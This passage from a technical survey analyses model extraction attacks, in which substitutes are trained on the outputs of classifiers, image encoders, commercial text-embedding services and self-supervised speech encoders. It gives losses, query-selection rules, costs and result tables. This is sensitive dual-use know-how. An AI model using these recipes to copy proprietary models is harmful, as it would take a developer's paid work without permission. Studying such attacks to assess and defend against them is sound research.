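Work on classifiers also shows that a substitute can learn from generated images without querying the victim. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "a photo of a church" and pre-trained a substitute on the pictures, using the category names as labels. They queried the victim only after this pre-training, and it returned one label per picture.

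On CIFAR-10, the victim was a ResNet-34 with 93.92% accuracy. The substitute was 80.6% accurate before any queries and 81.51% accurate after 5,000, so the victim's answers added less than one point. With 200,000 queries, the substitute reached 87.86%. Shi and colleagues also report 87% accuracy for 5,000 queries, which doesn't match their table.

Their results on ImageSquawk, a ten-category set of bird pictures, are even more lopsided. The copy reached 73.64% accuracy with 30 queries, about three per category, while the victim scored 92.47%. Thirty labels can't teach a network enough to reach that accuracy, so nearly all of the copy's skill must have come from the generated pictures. Shi and colleagues' comparison with older data-free attacks is weak evidence about extraction for the same reason. Those attacks trained a generator from scratch on the same small budgets and stayed close to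 the 10% expected from guessing.

An attacker could pre-train a substitute detector in the same way, but a prompt supplies only the category, not the box. A general-purpose model such as SAM 3 could draw the boxes, so the queries would only need to teach the substitute the victim's own conventions and mistakes. The attacker would then have a useful detector before querying the victim. Measuring the substitute's score without queries would therefore be even more necessary for judging what the attack took from the victim.

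Prompts are a bigger problem when the victim's subject is unusual. *Stealix* (2025), another attack on classifiers, evolves its prompts during the attack. In its example of a satellite-image classifier, copies get worse as the query images become less like the victim's data. SODM's prompts come from a list of category names, which is enough for a dog or a bus. If the victim detects objects in X-ray scans, Stable Diffusion might generate images so unlike real scans that the victim returns no detections.

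## How an encoder is copied from its output vectors

A detection service discards most of its candidate boxes before answering, but an encoder service can't do the same with its vectors because they are what it sells. The attacker uses these vectors in place of labels and trains the substitute to output the same vector as the victim for the same input.

Several methods that work on classifiers have no equivalent for encoders. An encoder has no categories, so it has no decision boundary for an attack like CloudLeak to trace and no probabilities from which to calculate the victim's uncertainty. Unlike a detector, though, an encoder always returns an output, even for an unrelated picture.

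### Image encoders

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) developed the method on encoders that had learned from unlabelled pictures, mostly by comparing altered versions of the same picture. A ResNet-50, a common encoder of this kind, returns 2,048 numbers per picture. The team tested their copies much as SUPERB tests speech encoders: for each labelled dataset, they trained a single linear layer on top of the frozen copy and compared its accuracy with the victim's.

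Images unrelated to the victim's training data were useful queries. A copy trained by querying a CIFAR-10 victim with 50,000 photographs of house numbers scored 71.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.0% for the victim. With only 500 queries, the copy scored 35.7%.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can copy more from vectors than from labels. They added a classification layer to an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a copy on the labels the resulting classifier produced. With its last layer retrained for each test, this copy scored 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on house numbers. A copy trained on the encoder's vectors scored 75.5% and 69.6%. The difference is larger on house numbers, probably because labels for ten kinds of animal and vehicle carry little information about digits.

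Developers often train an encoder with a small extra network on top, called the projection head, and discard the head afterwards. When the attacker first tried to rebuild the head and then compared the models through it, the copy scored 59.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.9% when the attacker compared the output vectors directly.

### Direct matching and contrastive losses

The attacker still has to choose how to measure the distance between two vectors. The simplest choice is the mean squared error. If v is the victim's vector for a picture, s the substitute's and D the number of entries,

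MSE = (1/D) Σᵢ (vᵢ − sᵢ)²

A contrastive loss instead asks whether s is closer to the victim's vector for the same picture than to its vectors for other pictures in the batch. The common form, InfoNCE, is

−log [ exp(cos(s, v)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(s, vⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum covers the victim's vectors vⱼ for every picture in the batch, including v. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity.

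Suppose the batch contains a dog, a wolf and a car, and τ is 0.1. The substitute's vector for the dog has a similarity of 0.8 with the victim's dog, 0.6 with its wolf and 0.1 with its car, which gives a loss of 0.13. If the similarity with the wolf drops to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.01, although the similarity with the victim's dog is still 0.8. This may be unhelpful, because if the victim places dogs and wolves close together, even a perfect copy has some loss left, and training pushes it away from the victim's vectors.

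On ImageNet, however, the contrastive loss did much better. The victim was a public ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images. The table shows the linear layer's percentage accuracy on five test sets.

| Encoder | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | House numbers | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | none | 90.33 | 71.45 | 94.9 | 79.39 | 91.9 |
| Copy, MSE | 200,000 | 56.1 | 22.6 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 87.6 |
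| Copy, InfoNCE | 200,000 | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| Copy, InfoNCE | 250,000 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |

In the headline result, the copy scored 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, against the victim's 91.9%, using a sixth as many pictures as the victim was trained on. But Fashion-MNIST barely separates good encoders from bad ones. One copy, trained with MSE on 50,000 queries, scored 82.1% on it but only 13.1% on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories where guessing would score 10%. On CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 categories, the copy trained on 200,000 queries scored 18 points below the victim.

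The queries in the table came from the victim's own training set, which probably wasn't a big advantage for the attacker. With 50,000 queries and InfoNCE, images from ImageNet's test set gave scores within five points of those from its training set on all five tests, and slightly higher scores on three.

Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that MSE tends to work better with few queries and InfoNCE with many. In the attack with house numbers, MSE scored 43.4% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, compared with 38.6% for InfoNCE. After 50,000 queries, MSE scored 61.6% and InfoNCE 71.8%.

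According to *BESA* (2025), a later attack on encoders, another 2022 attack, StolenEncoder, also stretches its query budget by training the substitute on altered copies of the query pictures as well as the originals.

### Commercial text encoders

Text encoders, usually called embedding models, turn a passage into one vector so that a search system can find passages with similar meanings. Many are paid services, unlike most image encoders. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) cites work from 2023 that copied sentence encoders through an interface that returned only their output vectors.

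Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) object in *Can't Hide Behind the API* that the 2023 attack assumed the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training data. They copied two live services, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, without that information. The substitutes were BERT base and BERT large, public language models with 110 million and 340 million weights.

OpenAI's vectors have 3,072 numbers and Cohere's have 1,024, while BERT base produces 768. The attackers averaged BERT's vectors for all the words in a passage and added a linear layer to convert the average to the victim's length. They trained on about 8.7 million passages and search queries, using the negative cosine similarity between the substitute's vector and the victim's as the loss. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Renting a graphics card for the 268 hours needed to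 train the larger substitute cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300.

Tamber and colleagues scored the copies with nDCG@10, which rates how well a system ranks its top ten search results from 0 to 100. On search tasks unlike the training data, the BERT large copy of Cohere's model averaged 47.1 against the victim's 52.8, and the copy of OpenAI's model averaged 46.7 against 52.5.

These scores alone don't show how much the attackers copied, because an independently trained model can score as well. Tamber and colleagues mention an openly trained model, also built on BERT base, that scores 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, where the two commercial models score 55.4 and 55.0. A better test is to have the substitute encode the search queries and compare them with passages that the victim has encoded. This works only if the substitute has learned the victim's coordinates, which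 an independently trained model would not share. The copy of Cohere's model scored 51.9 on this test, within a point of the victim, and the copy of OpenAI's model scored 47.4.

Cohere's model also took fewer vectors to copy. A substitute trained on 100,000 of its vectors did better on familiar search tasks than one trained on 400,000 of OpenAI's. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model also started from BERT, because it uses a BERT tokeniser to split text into pieces.

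The cosine loss worked better than the contrastive loss here. With 100,000 training examples from Cohere, the cosine loss averaged 52.1 over six search tasks, while a contrastive loss averaged 47.1 at a temperature of 0.05 and 21.2 at 0.01. Tamber and colleagues suggest that pushing similar texts apart may do harm, as in the example of the dog and the wolf.

Vector length may be another reason the two studies disagree. The commercial services return vectors scaled to length 1, for which MSE and cosine loss are equivalent. An image encoder's raw vectors vary in length, and MSE penalizes errors in both length and direction, while InfoNCE normally depends only on direction. Part of InfoNCE's advantage on ImageNet may therefore come from ignoring length. The ImageNet comparison did not include a plain cosine loss, which would have tested this.

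### The speech attack

The attack on speech encoders takes its loss from *DistilHuBERT* (Chang, Yang and Lee, 2021), a compression method that trains a student with two transformer layers to imitate HuBERT, which has twelve. In a transformer layer, each frame's vector takes in information from the other frames. The student has too few layers to pair one with each of the teacher's fourth, eighth and twelfth, so *DistilHuBERT* adds three prediction heads. Each head is a small network that takes the student's final vector for a frame and predicts the vector in one of those teacher layers. Because all three heads use the same vector, it has to contain the information needed to predict all three layers.

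Hsu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models*, turned this into an attack on HuBERT and WavLM. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training data. The attacker first trains a small substitute on unlabelled speech, using HuBERT's own training method, then chooses clips to send and finally trains the substitute on the returned vectors. The loss is

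L = Σₙ Σₜ [ −log σ( cos(hₜ⁽ⁿ⁾, ĥₜ⁽ⁿ⁾) ) + (1/D) · ‖hₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ − ĥₜ⁽ⁿ⁾‖₁ ]

The outer sum runs over the copied layers, n = 4, 8 and 12, and the inner sum runs over the frames t of the clip. hₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the victim's vector for frame t at layer n, ĥₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the prediction from the head for that layer, and D = 768 is the length of each vector.

The first term of the loss falls as the copy's output vector gets closer in direction to the original encoder's. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns their cosine similarity into a number between 0 and 1, and the term is the negative logarithm of that number. It is 0.31 for vectors pointing the same way, 0.69 for vectors at right angles and 1.31 for opposite vectors. The term never reaches zero, but this does no harm because only changes in the loss affect training.

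The second term is the mean absolute difference between the two vectors. It sums the absolute differences between corresponding entries and divides by D, so it is zero only when the vectors are identical.

Suppose the victim returns the vector (4, −2, 0, 2). One head predicts (2, −1, 0, 1), which has the right direction but half the length. Another predicts (4, −2, 0, −2), which has the wrong sign on the last number. The mean absolute difference is 1 for both predictions, but the first term of the loss is 0.31 for the first and 0.41 for the second.

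Chang and colleagues found that the two loss terms together worked better than either alone. Without the cosine term, their student's accuracy at recognising a speaker's intent fell from 94.99% to 93.36%, and its word error rate in transcription rose from 13.34% to 13.74%. They also started the student from some of HuBERT's own weights, which an attacker couldn't do. Starting from random weights changed the results very little, with 94.20% accuracy on intent and a word error rate of 13.41%.

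Neither loss term compares a frame with other frames, so this is direct matching. Hsu and colleagues did not try a contrastive loss, which might work badly on speech because neighbouring frames often belong to the same vowel and should have similar vectors.

### How much one answer contains

The longest clip in the attack is 15.6 seconds. At 50 frames a second and 768 numbers a frame, one answer contains

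15.6 × 50 × 768 × 3 = 1,797,120 numbers

from the three copied layers, or about 1.8 million. The street photograph described earlier returned three boxes and 18 numbers in all. Even a detector that found thirty objects would return only 180, a ten-thousandth as many.

The raw count overstates the difference. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) gives a sampling rate of 16,000 values a second, so the clip itself consists of 249,600 numbers. The output is seven times as long as this input, so it must be highly repetitive. Chang and colleagues skipped most of HuBERT's layers because neighbouring layers may contain similar information.

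The variety of the audio matters as well. An encoder would return about 41 million numbers for six minutes of speech, more than the 23 million weights in DistilHuBERT, but six minutes is only 23 full-length clips, with few voices and a small part of the vocabulary. A detector, by contrast, returns very few numbers about each of thousands of different scenes.

### The interface that the attack assumes

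All this depends on an interface that returns the vectors of every transformer layer for every frame. In 2022, Hsu and colleagues knew of no such service. They expected one to appear because companies already sold text embeddings, and they assumed it would return several layers because applications work better when they combine layers.

Some services now return vectors for audio, but they return far less. Gemini Embedding 2, in general release since April 2026, accepts up to 180 seconds of audio and returns one vector of at most 3,072 numbers, according to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* documentation. It embeds the sound without transcribing it first (Choi and Duerig, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). Amazon's Nova model takes up to 30 seconds at a time and, according to Amazon's *Using Nova Embeddings*, returns one vector per segment, also of at most 3,072 numbers. Neither service returns frame-level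 vectors or hidden-layer outputs.

So for a 15.6-second clip, the attacker gets about 1/585 of the output that the speech attack assumes. They could cut the recording into shorter clips to get more vectors, then use the text method, averaging the substitute's frames over each clip and matching the average to the service's vector with a cosine loss. That might copy the service's ability to search recordings by meaning. It would be less suited to transcription, which depends on what the speaker pronounced at each moment.

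HeAR, Google's encoder for coughs and breathing, may be the nearest thing to a self-supervised speech encoder offered through an interface. It was trained without labels and, according to Google, turns two-second clips into short vectors. McKay reported in *Google’s HeAR Model Now Available via Cloud API for Health Research* that researchers could use it through Google's cloud, and *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024) lists it as a research endpoint. It isn't a speech encoder like HuBERT, because its training sounds were not chosen for the words in them.

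Attackers have no need to extract an encoder whose developers publish the weights, as they do for HuBERT and WavLM. Google's *Read the EmbeddingGemma 2 technical report* introduces another open model that takes audio. The attack threatens only an encoder that is better than these and whose owner keeps it private while selling its output vectors.

### If only the last layer comes back

A service that returned every frame but only the last layer would still give 599,040 numbers for the 15.6-second clip. Chang and colleagues trained students to imitate different layers of HuBERT, with full access to the teacher, and their results show what a copy made from the last layer alone would probably lose.

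| Layers imitated | Intent, accuracy | Speaker identification, accuracy | Transcription, word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 and 12 | 94.99% | 73.54% | 13.34% |
| 12 only | 95.52% | 65.14% | 13.48% |
| 8 only | 96.89% | 61.52% | 12.28% |
| 4 only | 79.09% | 76.85% | 14.90% |

The student trained on only the last layer was about as good at intent and transcription, but eight points worse at telling speakers apart. The loss could be larger, since another student in the same paper, trained on the same layer in a slightly different set-up, identified just 43.44% of speakers. The fourth layer contains more information about the voice, and an attacker who can't see that layer has to recover the information from what remains of it in the last one.

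### If only a transcript comes back

Most commercial speech services return text. OpenAI's transcription interface returns the transcript, the languages, token log-probabilities and usage figures. xAI's *Inference API* returns transcript events while the audio streams in.

At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 15.6-second clip gives about 39 words. Two people reading the same sentence, one cheerful and one angry, can produce identical transcripts, so a substitute trained on transcripts learns almost nothing about voice or emotion. Word timestamps could help it match words to sounds, but OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide limits them to older models that shut down in February 2027.

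An attacker can still copy a model's ability to transcribe speech. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) describes attackers who tuned a local speech recogniser on a small set of a black-box recogniser's outputs to make adversarial recordings that would fool both. On a much larger scale, *Distil-Whisper* (2023) trained a smaller version of OpenAI's Whisper on Whisper's transcripts of 21,170 hours of speech. At the price Engadget gives for Meta's model, $3 per 1,000 minutes, transcribing that much audio would cost about $3,800.

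Distil-Whisper is weak evidence that transcripts can teach an encoder. Its developers copied Whisper's whole encoder into the student and kept it frozen, so the transcripts trained only the decoder, which turns the encoder's vectors into text. An attacker without the target encoder's weights would have to start from a public encoder such as HuBERT and fine-tune it on the transcripts. The result could be a good speech recogniser, but most of its encoder's abilities would come from the public encoder.

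## Choosing which speech to send, and how good the copies were

Hsu and colleagues published their attack on speech encoders as a preprint in November 2022, and no one seems to have published another by late 2026. Later attacks on audio models have had other targets. *AudioStealer* (2026), for example, recovers the text prompt used to generate a recording and does not copy the model. The evidence on choosing speech queries therefore comes from one set of experiments on two victims, HuBERT Base and WavLM Base+, which each have about 95 million weights.

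### The attack step by step

The attacker starts with a small network of seven convolutional layers, which turn the waveform into frames, followed by two transformer layers. Before making any query, they pre-train it on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of English audiobook readings, using HuBERT's method of hiding some frames and predicting which sound group each belongs to. The groups come from clustering simple measurements of the sound's spectrum for the first 250,000 steps, and the output of the network's own first transformer layer for the next 400,000.

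The attacker then picks clips from the same 960 hours, splitting recordings longer than 15.6 seconds and dropping those shorter than 2 seconds. The query budget H is 0.1, 1 or 10 hours, so the largest covers about 1% of the pool.

Finally, the attacker trains the substitute on the victim's vectors, using the loss from *DistilHuBERT*, for 10,000 × H steps of 24 clips each. At 0.1 hours, 24 full-length clips use up the budget, so each of the 1,000 steps trains on the same six minutes of speech.

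The HuBERT experiment is easier for the attacker than it sounds, because HuBERT Base and the substitute were trained in the same way on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Hsu and colleagues consider WavLM Base+ the more realistic victim. It was trained on 94,000 hours of speech, less than 1.1% of it from LibriSpeech.

### Four ways to choose clips

ActiveThief uses the answers to each batch of queries to improve its ranking of the next batch. Hsu and colleagues' attacker instead chooses all the clips before sending any, so the ranking depends entirely on what the substitute learned in pre-training.

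**Highest loss.** The attacker has no category probabilities from which to calculate entropy, so it uses the substitute's loss on the pre-training task, which is high on clips where the substitute predicts the hidden sounds badly. The attacker computes this loss for every clip and selects the clips with the highest loss until the budget is used up. A clip's loss can be high because the clip contains unfamiliar speech or because the recording is poor, and this method doesn't separate the two cases.

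**Content.** This rule spreads the queries out, much like k-center in ActiveThief. The attacker runs the substitute on every clip and sorts the frame vectors into 250 clusters, so that each frame becomes a cluster number, or token. They then drop immediate repeats, which turns 5-5-9-9-9-2-7 into 5-9-2-7, and collect every run of three tokens (a trigram). If X and Y are the trigram sets of clips x and y, the Jaccard distance between the clips is

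D(x, y) = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

If one clip has the tokens 5-9-2-7 and another has 5-9-2-4, the first contains the trigrams 5-9-2 and 9-2-7, and the second contains 5-9-2 and 9-2-4. The clips share one of the three distinct trigrams, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The attacker picks the first clip at random and then repeatedly adds the clip farthest from its nearest already chosen clip, a procedure called farthest-point sampling. Suppose the attacker has chosen clips A and B. Clip C is 0.95 from A and 0.60 from B, while clip D is 0.80 from both. The attacker adds D, because its nearest chosen clip is 0.80 away and C's is 0.60 away.

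The attacker can choose clips by their transcripts. RoBERTa, a language model, turns each transcript into one vector. The attacker groups these vectors into 250 clusters and takes clips evenly from all of them. This method needs transcripts, which the rest of the attack doesn't, and Hsu and colleagues tried it only on HuBERT.

**Most speakers.** The attacker takes clips from as many different people as possible. Hsu and colleagues added this rule after the other rules did badly on diarization, and they report results for WavLM only.

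### What the copies scored

Hsu and colleagues tested the copies on four SUPERB tasks: keyword spotting (recognising short command words), intent classification (identifying what a speaker is asking for in a command), emotion recognition (labelling the speaker's mood) and speaker diarization (identifying who is speaking when). Diarization is scored by error rate, so lower is better.

In the two tables below, a cell with three numbers gives the scores after 0.1, 1 and 10 hours of queries. All scores are percentages.

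| Victim: HuBERT Base | Intent | Keyword spotting | Emotion | Diarization (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 98.34 | 96.30 | 64.92 | 5.88 |
| Pre-trained substitute, no queries | 77.91 | 92.41 | 57.70 | 7.86 |
| Substitute, unlimited queries | 94.83 | 95.85 | 62.74 | 6.76 |
| No pre-training, random clips | 63.67 / 79.73 / 87.29 | 83.47 / 89.65 / 94.26 | 56.41 / 57.72 / 60.39 | 11.02 / 10.05 / 7.56 |
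| Pre-trained, random clips | 75.43 / 87.43 / 88.98 | 92.05 / 94.16 / 94.35 | 56.91 / 60.28 / 60.06 | 9.15 / 7.64 / 7.18 |
| Pre-trained, transcripts | 76.19 / 84.29 / 90.17 | 92.11 / 93.57 / 94.22 | 58.68 / 59.78 / 61.48 | 9.61 / 7.63 / 7.61 |
| Pre-trained, highest loss | 79.09 / 88.74 / 90.43 | 93.12 / 95.30 / 95.07 | 59.34 / 60.03 / 62.11 | 9.14 / 8.32 / 7.16 |
| Pre-trained, content | 77.54 / 88.72 / 91.27 | 92.08 / 94.45 / 95.29 | 57.99 / 60.36 / 61.49 | 9.28 / 7.80 / 6.93 |

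| Victim: WavLM Base+ | Intent | Keyword spotting | Emotion | Diarization (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 99.00 | 97.37 | 68.65 | 3.50 |
| Pre-trained substitute, no queries | 77.91 | 92.41 | 57.70 | 7.86 |
| Substitute, unlimited queries | 95.68 | 96.33 | 64.02 | 6.72 |
| No pre-training, random clips | 60.77 / 78.01 / 86.45 | 81.50 / 88.93 / 93.02 | 55.18 / 58.00 / 61.55 | 12.46 / 10.48 / 7.56 |
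| Pre-trained, random clips | 78.30 / 87.77 / 91.48 | 93.22 / 93.51 / 94.35 | 59.41 / 61.56 / 61.95 | 9.62 / 7.31 / 7.52 |
| Pre-trained, highest loss | 82.92 / 90.11 / 92.33 | 93.67 / 94.68 / 95.46 | 59.87 / 61.78 / 63.71 | 8.96 / 7.74 / 7.23 |
| Pre-trained, content | 79.41 / 90.40 / 92.17 | 93.18 / 94.55 / 95.13 | 58.84 / 62.29 / 62.70 | 8.74 / 7.77 / 6.84 |

Pre-training mattered far more than clip selection when there were few queries. With 0.1 hours of random clips, pre-training raised intent accuracy by 11.8 points for the HuBERT copy and 17.5 points for the WavLM copy. With 10 hours, the gains shrank to 1.7 and 5.0 points. The same thing happened in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues.

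The pre-trained substitute also makes the smallest attacks look better than they were. It already scored 92.41% on keyword spotting before the first query. Training it on HuBERT's outputs for six minutes of random clips made it worse on all four tasks, so an attacker with that budget would have done better not to query HuBERT. Intent accuracy, for example, fell from 77.91% to 75.43%.

Choosing the clips with the highest loss produced small gains instead of drops on three of the tasks: 0.7 points for keyword spotting, 1.2 for intent and 1.6 for emotion. The gain was larger on WavLM, where six minutes of speech chosen the same way raised intent accuracy by 5.0 points.

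Across keyword spotting, intent and emotion, the highest-loss rule beat random choice by an average of 1.5 points, and the content rule beat random choice by 0.9. The biggest lead over random choice was 4.6 points, for intent at 0.1 hours with WavLM. At 0.1 hours, the highest-loss rule did best on all three tasks for both victims. This is a little surprising, because only two dozen hard clips could easily have been an unrepresentative sample of speech.

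Hsu and colleagues give one score per set-up, and some look noisy. For example, the HuBERT copy trained on the highest-loss clips scored lower on keyword spotting after 10 hours (95.07%) than after one hour (95.30%). However, the highest-loss rule beat random choice in 17 of the 18 comparisons on these three tasks. Those comparisons are not independent, because they come from only six pairs of copies, each tested on all three tasks. The results still make it likely that the rule helps, but they don't show whether it is better than the content rule, which did best on diarization at 10 hours for both victims.

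Choosing clips by transcript was no better than choosing them at random. It scored only 0.1 points higher on average across the same three tasks, and with one hour of speech it lowered intent accuracy by 3.1 points. A transcript leaves out the voice, the accent and the recording conditions, so clips with varied topics may sound no more varied than random ones.

With 10 hours of queries, the best copies came within about a point of the unlimited-query copies on keyword spotting and emotion, and within three to four points on intent. On diarization, the unlimited-query copy of WavLM did much worse than WavLM itself, with an error rate of 6.72% against 3.50%. The unlimited-query copy of HuBERT had almost the same error rate, 6.76%, although HuBERT itself is much worse than WavLM at this task. This suggests the limit came from the small substitute model or the audiobook clips, which have one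 reader at a time, rather than from the victim's answers.

### Why speaker tasks got worse

Every copy trained on 0.1 hours of queries had a higher diarization error (8.74% to 12.46%) than the substitute had before any queries (7.86%). With one hour of queries, most pre-trained copies had a slightly lower error than the substitute's starting 7.86%, but the highest-loss copy of HuBERT was still worse, at 8.32%.

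Hsu and colleagues found the same problem with speaker identification when WavLM was the victim. The substitute identified 65.80% of speakers before any query, 55.17% after 0.1 hours of random clips, 65.90% after one hour and 71.42% after ten. The training schedule is probably the cause, because a network trained a thousand times on the same two dozen voices can learn them in detail and lose some of its ability to tell other people apart.

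Choosing clips from as many speakers as possible didn't solve this. It gave 56.55%, 64.76% and 71.55% on speaker identification at the three budgets, close to random choice, and a higher diarization error than random choice at all three. The rule had little room to improve on random choice at the smallest budget, because LibriSpeech has more than 2,000 readers and two dozen random clips will nearly always come from different people.

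Speaker variety mattered much more in an earlier attack on a speaker classifier, which names the speaker from a fixed list. *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues, 2022) used a victim trained on LibriSpeech and gave the attacker its architecture and training settings. When the attacker sent 19,160 of the victim's own training clips, chosen to include all the speakers, the copy was 80.06% accurate. With the same number of clips from 200 speakers, accuracy was only 37.58%.

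Clips of other people worked less well on that classifier. With 138,361 clips from VoxCeleb, another collection of voices, the copy reached 64.80% accuracy. Afonja and colleagues then trained a generator on VoxCeleb, and 3 million of its artificial clips raised the accuracy to 84.41%. Queries of pure noise gave 0% accuracy.

The difference between the two attacks probably comes from what the victims return. If the classifier never returns a certain speaker's name, the copy has no examples of that category. An encoder has no list of names, and its vectors describe any voice it receives.

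### Speech from another source

In the main experiments, the clips came from the same collection the attacker used for pre-training. An attacker who downloads a public pre-trained network may not know what data it was trained on. To simulate this, Hsu and colleagues kept the substitute pre-trained on LibriSpeech but took the clips from WSJ, which contains English readings of the *Wall Street Journal*, or AISHELL-1, a Mandarin collection.

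On these clips they found no obvious difference in intent accuracy between the selection rules and random choice, and they report the same for the other three tasks. Their diarization figures for HuBERT, again after 0.1, 1 and 10 hours, support this less clearly.

| Clips chosen by | LibriSpeech | AISHELL-1 | WSJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.15 / 7.64 / 7.18 | 9.09 / 8.25 / 7.21 | 8.55 / 8.44 / 7.80 |
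| Highest loss | 9.14 / 8.32 / 7.16 | 8.31 / 7.46 / 6.90 | 9.45 / 7.73 / 7.88 |
| Content | 9.28 / 7.80 / 6.93 | 9.21 / 8.20 / 6.88 | 9.50 / 7.82 / 7.93 |

On the Mandarin clips, the highest-loss rule had a lower error than random choice at every budget, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. On WSJ, it was worse at 0.1 hours, better at one hour and about level at ten hours. Differences of this size may be noise, and the WSJ results give an attacker no reason to expect a benefit from the rule.

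The selection rules probably fail on unfamiliar speech because they depend on the substitute's loss and clusters. A substitute trained only on English audiobooks will have a high loss on most Mandarin clips, so a high loss no longer identifies the useful ones. Its clusters also reflect English sounds, which makes distances between Mandarin clips less meaningful. Hsu and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

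The source of the clips also directly affected how well the copies performed. LibriSpeech clips usually gave the best results on keyword spotting, intent and emotion, while AISHELL-1 clips were slightly better on diarization.

Chang and colleagues saw a similar split when they distilled HuBERT with full access to it. Their student reached 93.17% on intent classification and 69.46% on speaker identification with 100 hours of LibriSpeech, 87.29% and 67.65% with 150 hours of Mandarin speech from AISHELL-1, and 90.22% and 64.14% with 81 hours of WSJ. The Mandarin speech gave the lowest score on English intent classification but a higher score than WSJ on speaker identification, though there was also nearly twice as much of it as of WSJ.

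### How good a copy could be

Developers who compress their own speech encoder can use its weights and as much audio as they like, so their results are a rough upper limit for an attacker whose substitute is about the same size.

*DistilHuBERT* normally discards the student model's three prediction heads after training. Hsu and colleagues kept the heads when they tested their copies, so the closest comparison is the *DistilHuBERT* student with its heads kept.

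*DPHuBERT* (Peng, Sudo and colleagues, 2023) starts with a complete copy of the teacher as the student. Training then removes the least useful attention heads, convolution channels and feed-forward units, cutting about 75% of the weights, while a distillation loss keeps the student close to the teacher. A second round of distillation recovers some of the performance lost to pruning. An attacker can't start this way because they don't have the teacher's weights.

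*SKILL* (Zampierin, Hacene and colleagues, 2024) kept the pruning but trained the student to match the average of each group of teacher layers with similar outputs, instead of a few layers picked by hand.

| Model, about 23 to 27 million weights | Keyword spotting | Intent | Emotion | Diarization (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from HuBERT, unlimited queries | 95.85 | 94.83 | 62.74 | 6.76 |
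| Distilled from HuBERT, heads kept | 96.20 | 94.17 | 62.73 | 5.97 |
| Pruned from HuBERT | 96.36 | 97.92 | 63.16 | 5.92 |
| Pruned from HuBERT, grouped layers | 96.23 | 97.53 | 63.83 | 6.46 |
| Copied from WavLM, unlimited queries | 96.33 | 95.68 | 64.02 | 6.72 |
| Pruned from WavLM | 96.27 | 98.58 | 65.24 | 5.53 |
| Pruned from WavLM, grouped layers | 96.75 | 98.37 | 66.22 | 5.53 |

The attack with unlimited queries did about as well as ordinary distillation on every task except diarization. This is unsurprising, since both used the same loss and nearly the same network. The pruned models did clearly better on diarization and on intent, where the gap was about three points.

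These comparisons also show roughly how much such scores vary. When Zampierin and colleagues retrained the pruned HuBERT model, its diarization error was 6.45%, against the 5.92% Peng and colleagues had reported, and its intent accuracy was 97.33%, against 97.92%. Many of the differences between the clip selection rules are no bigger than these gaps.

Part of the gap comes from the network's architecture, which an attacker can choose. Peng and colleagues list an earlier distilled model with 12 transformer layers of half the usual width and about 27 million weights. It scored 96.97% on intent classification, about two points higher than the attack's two-layer substitute.

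*DiceHuBERT* (Chi, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2025) compared students with different numbers and widths of layers that learned from the first-round version of HuBERT. A student with two full-width layers and 23 million weights identified 65.78% of speakers and got 13.17% of words wrong in transcription. A student with 12 half-width layers and 26 million weights identified 76.85% of speakers and got 7.97% of words wrong.

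They also trained the student to predict which cluster the teacher's vector for each hidden frame belongs to, as in HuBERT's own pre-training, rather than to copy the vector itself. With the half-width network, this gave a word error rate of 7.97%, compared with 9.97% for copying the vectors.

An attacker could compute such clusters from the vectors that a service returns, although no one seems to have tried it. This would probably work better for an attacker who can send a lot of speech than for one who can send only a little. Chi and colleagues' teacher labelled all 960 hours, and replacing a frame's 768 numbers with one cluster number discards detail that an attacker with answers for only six minutes of speech needs.

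Owning the weights also lets a developer change how an encoder works. Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, altered WavLM-Large to use only past audio and trained it inside a program that isolates one caller's voice for a speech recogniser. On Mandarin meetings, the recogniser got 15.69% of characters wrong when the program included the altered WavLM and 18.57% when it had no WavLM. Someone who buys only the encoder's output vectors would have to make such changes to their own copy.

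Chi and colleagues point out that earlier work on distilling HuBERT did not include a basic control: the same small network pre-trained without a teacher. They trained such a network, with 12 half-width layers, on LibriSpeech alone. Its word error rate was 8.44%, better than every earlier distilled model they compared it with, including the pruned one. Learning from HuBERT's clusters lowered this to 7.64%.

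The teacherless network also identified 77.40% of speakers, while Hsu and colleagues' best copy of WavLM identified 71.55% after 10 hours of queries. The six-point difference is approximate because the two teams may have trained their speaker classifiers differently, but it suggests that this attacker would have improved speaker identification more by pre-training a deeper, narrower network than by querying the victim with 10 hours of speech.

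## Recovering the weights themselves

The attacks on detectors and speech encoders described so far copy only behaviour. An attacker who succeeds at parameter extraction has a copy that matches the victim on every input, including unusual ones, and can use it to compute adversarial examples against the victim directly. The attacker solves equations for the weights, using methods borrowed from codebreaking, instead of training a substitute.

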